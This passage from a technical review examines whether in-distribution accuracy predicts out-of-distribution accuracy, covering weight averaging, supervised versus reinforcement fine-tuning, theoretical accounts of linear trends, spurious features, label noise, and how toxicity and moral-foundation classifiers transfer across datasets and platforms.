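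So even models from 2021 could exceed the ceiling. The gain in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is modest, and its size depends on using ImageNet as the only ID test. But the gain in OOD accuracy was large, and it doesn't depend on any baseline. On six further shifts, including satellite images from new places and times, the mixture was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, while losing at most 0.3 points of ID accuracy.

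It is surprising that averaging a model's weights with those of its fine-tuned version works, because averaging two networks trained separately from random weights gives a network that performs no better than chance. Fine-tuning apparently keeps the model close enough to its starting point that accuracy stays high all the way between the two. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the original model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged model's predictions tended to follow whichever model was more accurate on those images.

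They also found that ID accuracy is a poor guide to choosing training settings. Models trained with two different learning rates (which control how far each training step moves the weights) differed in accuracy by no more than 0.3 points on ImageNet, but by up to 8 points under shift. Andreassen and colleagues had found that the learning rate mattered little, but they started from other models and checked this on CIFAR-10.

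The method suits language models because it needs an original model that can already attempt the task. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies it to models fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Given several attempts at a problem, the mixture was more likely than the fine-tuned model to find a correct answer. Reinforcement learning also worked better and needed less data when it started from the mixture. These results are limited to mathematics, so they do not show whether mixing preserves a language model's accuracy on other kinds of task.

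### Instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained models

Recent chatbots differ from the models in these studies because their developers fine-tune them on a wide range of instructions, which prepares them for zero-shot use. *Question: How do Large Language Models perform on the Question Answering tasks?* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with smaller ones fine-tuned on SQuAD2, a later version of SQuAD. The smaller models scored higher on SQuAD2, but the best instruction-tuned models scored higher on three of five other question-answering sets. Similarly, for models that grade other models' answers, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends zero-shot use over fine-tuning when the only available training data come from another domain. The trade-off of 2022 still seems to apply to narrow fine-tuning.

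Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers written in advance. Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". If the slogan were right, RL might be a way past the ceiling.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the result behind the slogan and then examined what happened earlier in training. One of their tasks is a card game in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters learned the answer format within 50 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at regular intervals), and its OOD accuracy peaked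 at checkpoint 140. After that, OOD accuracy declined while ID accuracy kept rising. RL then recovered part of the lost accuracy but generally did not beat the early peak.

Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a more realistic setting, with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, both on mathematics. Their OOD score averages six tests of science and general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

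| Qwen2.5 model | Stage | Mathematics (ID) | Other tests (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Early peak | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| | End of supervised fine-tuning | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| | After RL | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | Early peak | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| | End of supervised fine-tuning | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| | After RL | 50.8 | 43.6 |

This decline is worse than the one in the image study because OOD performance itself fell, not just effective robustness. RL recovered most of the loss in the larger model and just over a third in the smaller one. The larger model's final result is arguably better than its early peak, since it scored 3.2 points higher in mathematics and only 0.6 lower elsewhere. The comparison also unfairly favors the early peak, because the researchers picked that checkpoint for its high OOD score, which a developer without the OOD tests could not do.

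Results differed widely across the tests that make up the average. After RL, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, above its early peak of 67.1. Its instruction-following score fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during supervised fine-tuning and rose only to 52.3 after RL.

RL also has to start from a suitable checkpoint. In the card game it helped only when started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model was already solving roughly 40% to 80% of problems of the type it was trained on. Jin and colleagues argue that RL needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from. They suggest it can help because many hands have several correct solutions, and RL rewards any that work, while supervised fine-tuning favours only the one in the training data.

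Another explanation is that RL changes the model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved earlier abilities much better. The amount a model forgot depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Mixing in the original weights also moves a model back towards its starting point, so it may work for a reason related to why RL does.

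Researchers still disagree about whether RL itself causes the better generalisation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains copies of the same model on the same dataset with either RL or supervised fine-tuning, and finds that RL generalises well across subjects while supervised fine-tuning sometimes damages general abilities. But RL generates many solutions to each problem, so it can still learn more from the same dataset. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also matches the number of solutions. Supervised fine-tuning then generalised about as well as RL, and did better with solutions from two sources. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can equal or beat RL with suitable data. These results fit the earlier evidence that the variety of the training data matters more than the training method.

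Many of these comparisons also use "out-of-distribution" in a different sense from the SQuAD studies. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), for example, it refers to general abilities acquired in pretraining that fine-tuning did not target. A model that keeps its score on a science exam while learning mathematics has retained an old skill rather than applied a new one to unfamiliar material. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes this criticism of the literature, and adds that many studies used small or early models and that some trained them only briefly.

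RL has therefore improved the trade-off compared with long supervised fine-tuning, but nobody in this debate has shown that it raises the ceiling. That would require fitting a baseline trend over many models and finding RL-trained models above it at high ID accuracy, whereas these studies compare a few models at a few stages of training. The answer may also depend on the OOD test used. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo2 and OPT models on several OOD sets throughout fine-tuning. After adjusting for ID performance, they found that performance on one OOD set correlated positively with performance on another in some models and negatively in others.

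## Why the two accuracies move together, and when they stop

Effective robustness needs a baseline trend, and researchers found the known trends by experiment. Older theory did not predict them. It limits the gap between ID and OOD accuracy based on how much the two distributions differ, but allows any OOD accuracy within that limit. Extending the measure to a new kind of task, such as judging whether a comment is harmful, therefore requires knowing why the two accuracies move together.

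### A case where the line can be derived

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues derived the trend for a simple case. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Examples of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the total.

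For the class centred on μ, the total has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖ its length. The classifier is right when the total is above zero. The chance of that depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero, and the probit of an accuracy is exactly that number. (An accuracy of 84% has a probit of about 1, because a normal variable is above the point one standard deviation below its mean 84% of the time.) So

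probit(ID accuracy) = w·μ / (σ‖w‖)

and the other class gives the same result by symmetry.

The shift multiplies the class centres by α, which brings the classes closer together if α is below 1. It multiplies the noise by γ. It also pushes the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along some line Δ. Putting the new centres and noise into the formula gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × cos(w, Δ)

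The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term contains the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the push, which varies between classifiers and could scatter them away from the line. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the direction of the push is random and independent of the classifier. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. The cosine is typically about 1/√d, so the scatter vanishes as d grows.

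Miller and colleagues simulated a case with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. The slope is 0.7, which gives these predictions:

| ID accuracy | ID probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% |

If σ is 1, the random term typically moves these figures by less than a tenth of a point. But if an adversary sees the 90% classifier first and aims the push directly against its weights, the cosine is −1 and OOD accuracy falls to 65%. Pretraining on other data can have the opposite effect, because that data may contain information about the shift. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy and a cosine of 0.3 would score 85% OOD, almost four points above the line. This may be why different pretraining data can lift a model above the trend when more of the same training data cannot.

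The theory also predicts that the line should hold if the shifted data vary in the same pattern as the originals, apart from a change of scale, and break if the pattern changes. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so adding independent noise to every pixel changes the pattern. ID and OOD accuracy were only loosely related under independent noise (r² = 0.44), but closely related when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images (r² = 0.93).

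That is decent support for such a crude model, though real trends differ from it in some ways. The derived line passes through zero, so a classifier at chance on one distribution is also at chance on the other, but the fitted trend for ImageNetV2 has an offset. The proof also covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in the simulation.

Not every possible classifier falls on the line, either. If the 95% classifier from the table answered by coin toss one time in nine, its ID accuracy would drop to 90% and its OOD accuracy to 83.4%, about two points above the trend. Miller and colleagues note that mixing in random answers always has this effect when the trend is curved in raw percentages, and they knew of no other way to get far from the trend on shifts like CIFAR-10.1 while training only on ID data.

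### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer a different explanation that doesn't assume normal distributions. They start from the fact that image classifiers get the same pictures right and wrong far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. A weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of pictures for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

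Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The test pictures then fall into four bands: 60% that all three models get right, 10% that only the better two do, 10% that only the best does, and 20% that none does. If the first band shrinks to 50% on a new test set and the two middle bands each grow to 12%, the accuracies become 50%, 62% and 74%, which lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. The line bends only if the two middle bands change by different proportions.

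Mania and Sra prove that models stay near a line when they share mistakes and the shift is moderate, and show by example that neither condition is enough alone. A large enough shift could change the three nested models' accuracies to 50%, 90% and 90%. If the models instead err independently, even a shift as mild as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the middle model 16 points off the line between the other two. With nested models under the same shift, it could be at most 5.5 points off.

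A model that makes different errors from the rest need not follow the trend, even under a mild shift, and may fall below it as easily as above it. Mania and Sra guessed that this is why CLIP lies above the ImageNet trend, but did not test it. This explanation also fits the finding that image models at their peak robustness correctly label some pictures that every ordinary model mislabels.

Mania and Sra did not know whether models make similar mistakes because of their data, their design or something else. Their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10, some rare patterns of right and wrong answers became up to 2.7 times as common on the new test set, which is too large a change for a useful guarantee, yet the models' accuracies still fell along a line. Mania and Sra also give a reason not to treat the probit scale as special, since for the ImageNet models a line with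 one bend fitted raw accuracies almost as well as a straight line fitted probits (r² of 0.997 against 0.998).

### Shifts without a single line

The worst exception Miller and colleagues reported was Camelyon17, the set of tissue slides from different hospitals described earlier. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter in OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced it. Part of the cause may be that pieces of the same slide look alike, so the test set holds less independent evidence than its size suggests. OOD accuracy also became more erratic when the researchers built a CIFAR-10 test set from many altered copies of a few pictures.

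Sometimes there is more than one line. Models trained on ImageNet can sort CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, because the categories overlap. These models formed a separate trend on CIFAR-10.2, another remake of the CIFAR-10 test set. Their ID and OOD accuracies were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10, but still not equal. Part of the usual gap therefore seems to come from learning the peculiarities of the ID training set, and part from the new pictures being harder for current models. (People do about equally well on both sets.)

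### Trends that slope downwards

In these exceptions, ID accuracy is a poor and sometimes misleading guide to OOD accuracy. The usual cause is a spurious feature, a cue that supports a shortcut like the word-overlap rule in MNLI. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand, from which a model may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. The more the model relies on grass, the better it does on similar photographs and the worse it does on photographs of cows at the beach.

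Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs in practice. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained classifiers with an objective that favored relying on different features from one another. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy clearly fell as ID accuracy rose, though sometimes only after the two had first risen together.

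When they then plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band instead of a slope. Earlier large studies had mostly compared finished models of different designs, so they could have missed the slope too.

Teney and colleagues found some trade-off between the two accuracies in four of five further datasets, including two text datasets. In one, a tiny version of BERT assigned research abstracts from different years to 172 subjects, and showed a clear trade-off between accuracy on the period it was trained on and accuracy on the other period. In the other, CivilComments, the task was to label internet comments as toxic or not. Fine-tuning the whole model produced a noticeable trade-off, but retraining only its last layer produced hardly any. The OOD score for CivilComments was accuracy on the combination of topic and label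 that the model handled worst, so it measures uneven performance more than performance on a new source. In the fifth dataset, hospital records, the two accuracies mostly rose together.

These patterns concern versions of one model, trained for different lengths of time or by different methods, and they are compatible with an upward trend across models of very different ability. They matter most to a developer deciding when to stop training, because looking at ID accuracy alone would lead them to pick the wrong version. Teney and colleagues did not estimate how common the problem is. The best systems for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task, beat all of their models on both ID and OOD accuracy, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit.

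Wrong labels can make a spurious feature more damaging. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of building or land use was artificially linked to the region. Their results depended on the labels and on how thoroughly the networks had learned them:

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation of ID to OOD accuracy |
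|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | No | Positive, but weaker |

Coloured digits gave a similar result, with a positive relation at low label noise and a negative one at high label noise. In the satellite experiment, the spurious link alone did not make the trend negative, perhaps because the test data only weakened or removed the link. By contrast, the test data reversed the link in one of the datasets where Teney and colleagues found a trade-off, which consists of pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

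No general rule explains a wrong label, so a network can only reproduce it by giving a little weight to many irrelevant details of that example. These weights do limited harm on ID data, but a shift can change many of the details at once, and the small effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gets an example right by a margin of 5, and the shift lowers that margin by an average of 0.5 for each irrelevant feature the classifier uses, with a standard deviation of 1. By their bound, the chance of an error is at least 46% with 20 such features, and an error is almost certain with 100.

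Their theorem assumes that the shift pushes against the classifier's weights on average, which Miller and colleagues rule out by assuming a random, independent direction. The two results don't conflict because they describe different shifts, and which one applies to a real shift is an empirical question. Collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily help. In a simulation with a label noise rate of one half, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they also contained more wrong labels to memorise. That noise rate is extreme, however, and stopping training before the network had memorised everything was enough to restore the upward trend.

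### What an average can hide

Even a nearly perfect trend may not hold for all of the data behind it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the OOD test set for examples on which the models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They then checked the chosen examples on models that had played no part in the search. A correlation of 1 means that the two accuracies rise together exactly, and −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises. (They transformed accuracies with the probit first.)

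| Task | Correlation, whole OOD set | Chosen subset | Correlation, chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 |
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality | 0.85 | 50,000 of 71,433 | −0.83 |

The comment classifiers were 710 language models from the generation of BERT and GPT-2. For nearly half of the comments, models that scored better on familiar data tended to score worse on new data. This pattern was not visible in the overall results.

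Two checks suggest that the result doesn't come merely from searching through so many examples. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and the X-ray result held when the models used for the search and for the check had different architectures. The size of the effect varied. In a set of objects drawn in different styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the data.

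The result for the toxic comments may have a simpler explanation than a subtle shortcut. Most comments are not toxic, so a model that rarely labels a comment toxic may gain overall accuracy while missing more of the toxic ones. A subset made up of toxic comments and harmless ones that every model gets right could then produce a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues could rule out a similar explanation for the X-rays, because the share of patients with no abnormality was nearly the same in the subset as in the whole set (39% against 38%). Under either explanation, the result matters to a user who cares about the toxic comments. The correlation of −0.96 shows how regular the pattern is, but not how much accuracy the better models lose.

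The result applies to models trained on the ID data. When the researchers gave the image tasks to vision-language models without further training, accuracy on the chosen subsets rose with ID accuracy (correlations of 0.62 to 1.00). They warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets may be equally unfamiliar to these models, or equally familiar from pretraining.

A strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy may mean that the benchmark is a weak test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identified the conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. On most popular benchmarks, they do. These benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing shortcuts, because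 the shortcuts still work on the shifted data.

Checking for a trend requires labelled data from the new source. Methods that don't use labels, such as those based on a model's confidence, are not yet a substitute. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. The methods mostly succeeded on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts.

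### When to expect a trend

No theorem covers a language model that judges a new kind of question. The derivations and the failures together suggest that ID accuracy will predict OOD accuracy when these conditions hold:

- The correct label depends on the same things in both datasets, and cues that helped in training do not point the other way in the new data.
- Nobody chose or wrote the new examples to defeat the models under test.
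- The models learned the task from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes.
- The training labels are mostly right, or the models have not memorised the wrong ones.
- The trend also appears within the groups of cases that matter, when researchers plot them separately.

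## Moral and harm classifiers on data they were not trained on

The first condition, that the correct label depends on the same things in both datasets, is hard to guarantee for judgments of what is wrong or harmful. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. Moving from film reviews to toaster reviews is mostly covariate shift, because "is this reviewer satisfied?" means the same thing in both. Between moral or harm datasets, the rule for assigning labels often changes too, which is concept shift.

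A harm classifier can lose a lot of accuracy on a new site because the site's rules are different, even if it misreads none of the comments. Suppose a model learns to flag comments from a news site that removes every insult, and is then used on a site that removes only attacks on ethnic or religious groups. It would wrongly flag a comment calling a referee an idiot, which breaks the first site's rule but not the second's. Making the model larger would not fix this, but telling it the new rule might.

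People also dispute what the labels for moral judgments are supposed to record. Delphi, a moral-judgment model from 2021 (not the question-answering system of the same name), learned from text that paired situations with people's judgments of them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) recounts critics' objection that Delphi's makers were aiming at normative ethics, or what is right, but had trained it on descriptive ethics, or what people say is right. If labels record what a group of people thinks, the correct answer can differ between groups. But if they are meant to record what is right, at least one of the groups that disagree is wrong, and the dataset can't be used to determine which.

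### Disagreement and the highest possible score

If two annotators give the same yes-or-no verdict on 80% of comments, a classifier scored against one annotator's labels can look worse than it is. How much worse depends on why the annotators disagree. The table shows two extreme cases.

| | Random slips | Contested comments |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disagreement | Each annotator departs from a shared verdict on a random 11% of comments | On 40% of comments each verdict is a coin toss, and on the rest everyone agrees |
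| A second annotator's score against the first | 80% | 80% |
| Best possible score against one annotator | 89% | 80% |
| Best possible score against a majority of three | 96% | 80% |

If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, a good classifier can score higher than a second annotator, and collecting more labels per comment raises the maximum score. If they disagree because the comments are contested, the maximum is 80% however many labels are collected. Real data probably fall somewhere in between. In either case, a classifier that scores 80% on new data matches the labels as often as another person would.

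The cap that annotator disagreement puts on accuracy can also differ between the two datasets, and this difference is easy to mistake for a loss of robustness. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report annotator agreement for three collections of text labelled with the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On whether a text expresses care, the agreement scores correspond to annotators giving the same answer about 86% of the time for tweets, 84% for Reddit comments and 67% for news. Trained annotators labelled the tweets and Reddit comments, and crowdworkers labelled the news. A classifier trained on tweets and tested on news would lose accuracy even if it did as well as a human annotator on both.

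### Facts that the text leaves out

The correct moral label for a comment can depend on facts that aren't in the text. "You're dead to me" may be a joke between friends or a threat from a stranger. Suppose it is a joke 90% of the time on a small forum of friends and 20% of the time on a public one. A classifier trained on the first forum with only the text as input will learn to label the comment harmless, and will be wrong about it 80% of the time on the second.

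The usual correction for distribution shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. It can't help here, because the comments on the two forums are identical. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem in general. In their account, a variable can be missing because it lies outside the text, like the identity of the writer or the annotator, or because it is in the text but the model's numerical representation loses it. They derive a bound on how far an estimate of the loss on new data can be off after the usual correction:

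error of the estimate ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

C_Y measures how much the missing variables would help to predict the outcome, and C_D measures how much they would help to tell the old source from the new one. ρ measures how closely these two effects coincide. The other terms can be estimated from the available data. σ is larger when the outcome is hard to predict from the representation, and ν is larger when the representation differs more between the two sources. Because the terms multiply, a missing fact matters only if it both affects the label and differs between sources, as the relationship between the speakers does in the forum example.

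Lin and colleagues then trained linear models to do well in the worst case, for a range of assumed values of ρ × C_Y × C_D. For hate speech, the models trained on Reddit comments and tested on comments from the social network Gab performed best at a value of about 0.06. For ratings of how positive a sentence sounds, the best value was about 0.8 when the training and test sentences differed in how positive their writers meant them to be.

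So missing facts seem to matter little for the hate-speech shift between Reddit and Gab. But the dataset's Reddit posts come from parts of the site whose users were likely to resemble Gab's, and Lin and colleagues note that the two sources may not differ much. The two experiments also represented text differently, which affects how much information goes missing.

### Toxicity compared with other tasks

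To find out whether harm judgments behave like other tasks under distribution shift, researchers need to test similar models on both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, come closest with BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three for out-of-distribution testing. They fine-tuned small, base and large versions of T5 and DeBERTa, varying the amount of training data, the length of training and the number of weights they adjusted.

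| Task | Training data | How OOD performance changed as ID performance rose |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | Rose steadily |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments, from a news-comment platform | Rose steadily on two test sets, fell on the third |
| Inference | MNLI | Fell, then rose |
| Naming people, places and organisations | Wikipedia sentences | Rose steadily |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Rose slowly, then quickly |

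Yuan and colleagues suggest that models trained on inference first learn shortcuts such as word overlap, which hurt performance on the new data, and later learn the task itself. They explain the slow start in question answering similarly.

The toxicity set on which OOD accuracy fell, AdvCivil, consists of Civil Comments to which an automated attack added typos and distracting sentences. Yuan and colleagues think that models gained ID accuracy by relying on shortcuts, which the attack then removed. Some of their other results suggest a simpler explanation. The next table shows accuracy on the four toxicity sets for two prompted models and a fine-tuned one.

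| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters, zero-shot | 10.6% | 80.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | 89.7% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 59.7% |
| T5-large, fine-tuned on Civil Comments | 87.2% | 57.5% | 63.8% | 68.8% |

The accuracies in the first two rows add up to between 100% and 104% in every column, as one would expect if T0 called almost everything toxic and LLaMA called almost everything harmless. In that case, only about a tenth of the Civil Comments test set would be toxic, compared with about four fifths of AdvCivil. A model that simply labeled fewer comments toxic would then gain accuracy on Civil Comments, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen and lose it on AdvCivil. This would produce both the rising trends and the falling one without the model learning anything about toxicity.

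This can't be the full explanation, since the fine-tuned T5-large does far better on AdvCivil than LLaMA when their scores on Civil Comments are similar. But on Implicit Hate, a collection of tweets, T5-large is only about as accurate as a program that labels every tweet harmless. The toxicity trends are therefore weak evidence that harm judgments transfer in the same way as sentiment.

### Transfer to seven other toxicity datasets

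Yuan and colleagues chose the OOD sets for their benchmark, BOSS, partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, so BOSS overstates the typical drop in performance. Before choosing, they tested T5-large on all seven candidate toxicity sets. The similarity scores below compare the average meaning of each set's texts with that of Civil Comments, and a score of 100 means the two averages are identical.

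| Test set | What counts as toxic | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (ID) | Toxicity rating of at least 0.5 | 100 | 87.2% |
| OLID, tweets | Offensive language | 76 | 85.0% |
| Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | Hate speech | 67 | 80.4% |
| HSOL, tweets containing listed toxic words | Hate speech or offensive language | 51 | 76.0% |
| AbuseAnalyzer, posts from Gab | Hateful content | 80 | 74.4% |
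| ToxiGen, statements written by GPT-3 about 13 minority groups | Toxic content, often subtle | 62 | 68.8% |
| Implicit Hate, tweets | Explicit or implied hate | 69 | 63.8% |
| AdvCivil, altered Civil Comments | Same as Civil Comments | 95 | 57.5% |

Accuracy falls by about 15 points on average over all seven sets, but by 24 over the three that entered the benchmark. Accuracy on the three sets of tweets ranges from 64% to 85%, so moving to Twitter is not a single kind of shift. Similarity of content to Civil Comments doesn't explain the range either, because HSOL is the least similar set but Implicit Hate is harder.

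How people express hate probably matters more. HSOL's collectors searched for toxic words, which a classifier can also use, but Implicit Hate includes tweets that avoid such words. The datasets also define toxicity differently, and these scores don't show whether the model misunderstood a tweet or judged it by another dataset's definition. The share of toxic examples may also vary between datasets, which would make their accuracies hard to compare directly.

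### Model size in BOSS

For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues found that the results fell along two lines. T5-small mostly followed a shallow line, while T5-base and T5-large followed a steeper one, gaining more OOD accuracy for each point of ID accuracy, that started at about 85% ID accuracy. The steeper line may reflect the larger models' higher accuracy rather than their size, because a single trend of the kind described earlier also gets steeper in raw percentages as accuracy rises. On the invented trend, each extra point of ID accuracy adds about 1.2 OOD points between 60% and 80%, and about 1.9 between 90% and 95%.

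Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a T5 with 3 billion parameters, about four times as many as T5-large. The table compares the two models on the four tasks where both have scores, with OOD scores averaged over the three test sets. Scores are F1 for question answering and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | ID, T5-large → T5-3B | OOD, T5-large → T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 → 90.6 | 57.5 → 58.7 |
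| Toxicity | 87.2 → 86.3 | 63.4 → 64.8 |
| Inference | 89.4 → 90.6 | 45.5 → 51.9 |
| Question answering | 93.1 → 94.4 | 50.8 → 52.9 |

Only inference shows a large gain. For toxicity, the larger model did slightly worse on familiar data and slightly better on new data, which could be a small gain in robustness. But the paper reports the smaller fine-tuned model's average OOD accuracy as 63.4% in one set of results and 59.6% in another, and that 3.8-point difference is larger than the 1.5-point gain from size.

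The prompted models of 2023 had mixed results on toxicity. With only an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.1% on Civil Comments, 11 points below the fine-tuned T5-large. It beat T5-large by 23 points on AdvCivil and 4 on ToxiGen, but trailed it by 11 on Implicit Hate. On most other tasks, prompted models outperformed fine-tuned ones more consistently on the new datasets. Yuan and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of these datasets were in the prompted models' pretraining data.

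### Moral foundations on held-out text

Moral classification shows a large gap even when the data source stays the same. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to identify the moral foundation behind a situation, using 7,500 examples at a time from two datasets, SocialChem and MIC. They also fine-tuned it to identify the foundation behind short rules of thumb, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." For comparison, they trained BERT on SST film reviews.

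Accuracy on held-out examples was similar to accuracy on training examples for the film reviews, but much lower for the moral tasks. With the rules of thumb, BERT reached almost 100% on its training examples within a few passes but did much worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues then reduced the moral tasks to two categories, like the sentiment task, and increased the training data in steps from 1,000 examples towards 210,000. Held-out accuracy rose towards 100% on film reviews, improved only slightly on MIC, and did not improve on SocialChem.

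The held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so this is a failure to generalise in-distribution. It affects how a later OOD test should be read, because much of a moral classifier's loss in performance may already be present before the data source changes.

Liu and colleagues explain the gap by noting that texts with similar moral content don't always have similar wording. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" share almost no wording, but the annotators assigned both to authority. A model that groups texts by wording needs similarly worded examples in its training data to classify such cases correctly.

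In a further experiment, they fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to judge situations. For at least 97% of test situations, the more closely a training situation resembled the test situation in the model's internal representations, the more probability the model gave to that training situation's judgment. This fits their explanation, but a model that had learned the task well would probably show a similar pattern.

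Disagreement among annotators could also produce this gap. Liu and colleagues argue that the tasks can't be too difficult, since BERT learned the training examples almost perfectly. But networks can also memorise wrong labels, as Sanyal and colleagues found with satellite images. If annotators often disagree about which foundation applies, their disagreement will limit held-out accuracy, and more data labelled in the same way won't raise that limit. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how closely a second group of annotators' labels match the existing ones.

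### From Reddit to Twitter and back

Moral classifiers do worse on text from a source they were not trained on. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa on about 35,000 tweets or about 18,000 Reddit comments and tested it on both platforms. The tweets cover seven topics, including the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy, and the Reddit comments cover US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The scores are ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random text containing the moral concern above a random text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. In each pair of scores, the first is for a model trained on the test platform and the second is for a model trained on the other platform.

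| Moral concern | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.862 → 0.800 | 0.940 → 0.860 |
| Care | 0.896 → 0.823 | 0.897 → 0.811 |
| Fairness | 0.830 → 0.745 | 0.906 → 0.770 |
| Loyalty | 0.878 → 0.777 | 0.866 → 0.713 |
| Authority | 0.869 → 0.775 | 0.899 → 0.749 |
| Sanctity | 0.859 → 0.804 | 0.875 → 0.761 |

Every score falls on data the models were not trained on, but all the models still do much better than guessing. Detecting whether a text has any moral content transfers better than identifying most specific moral concerns. Loyalty transfers worst, both from Reddit to Twitter and from Twitter to Reddit. The losses are larger for models trained on Reddit and tested on Twitter, perhaps because the Reddit collection is half the size.

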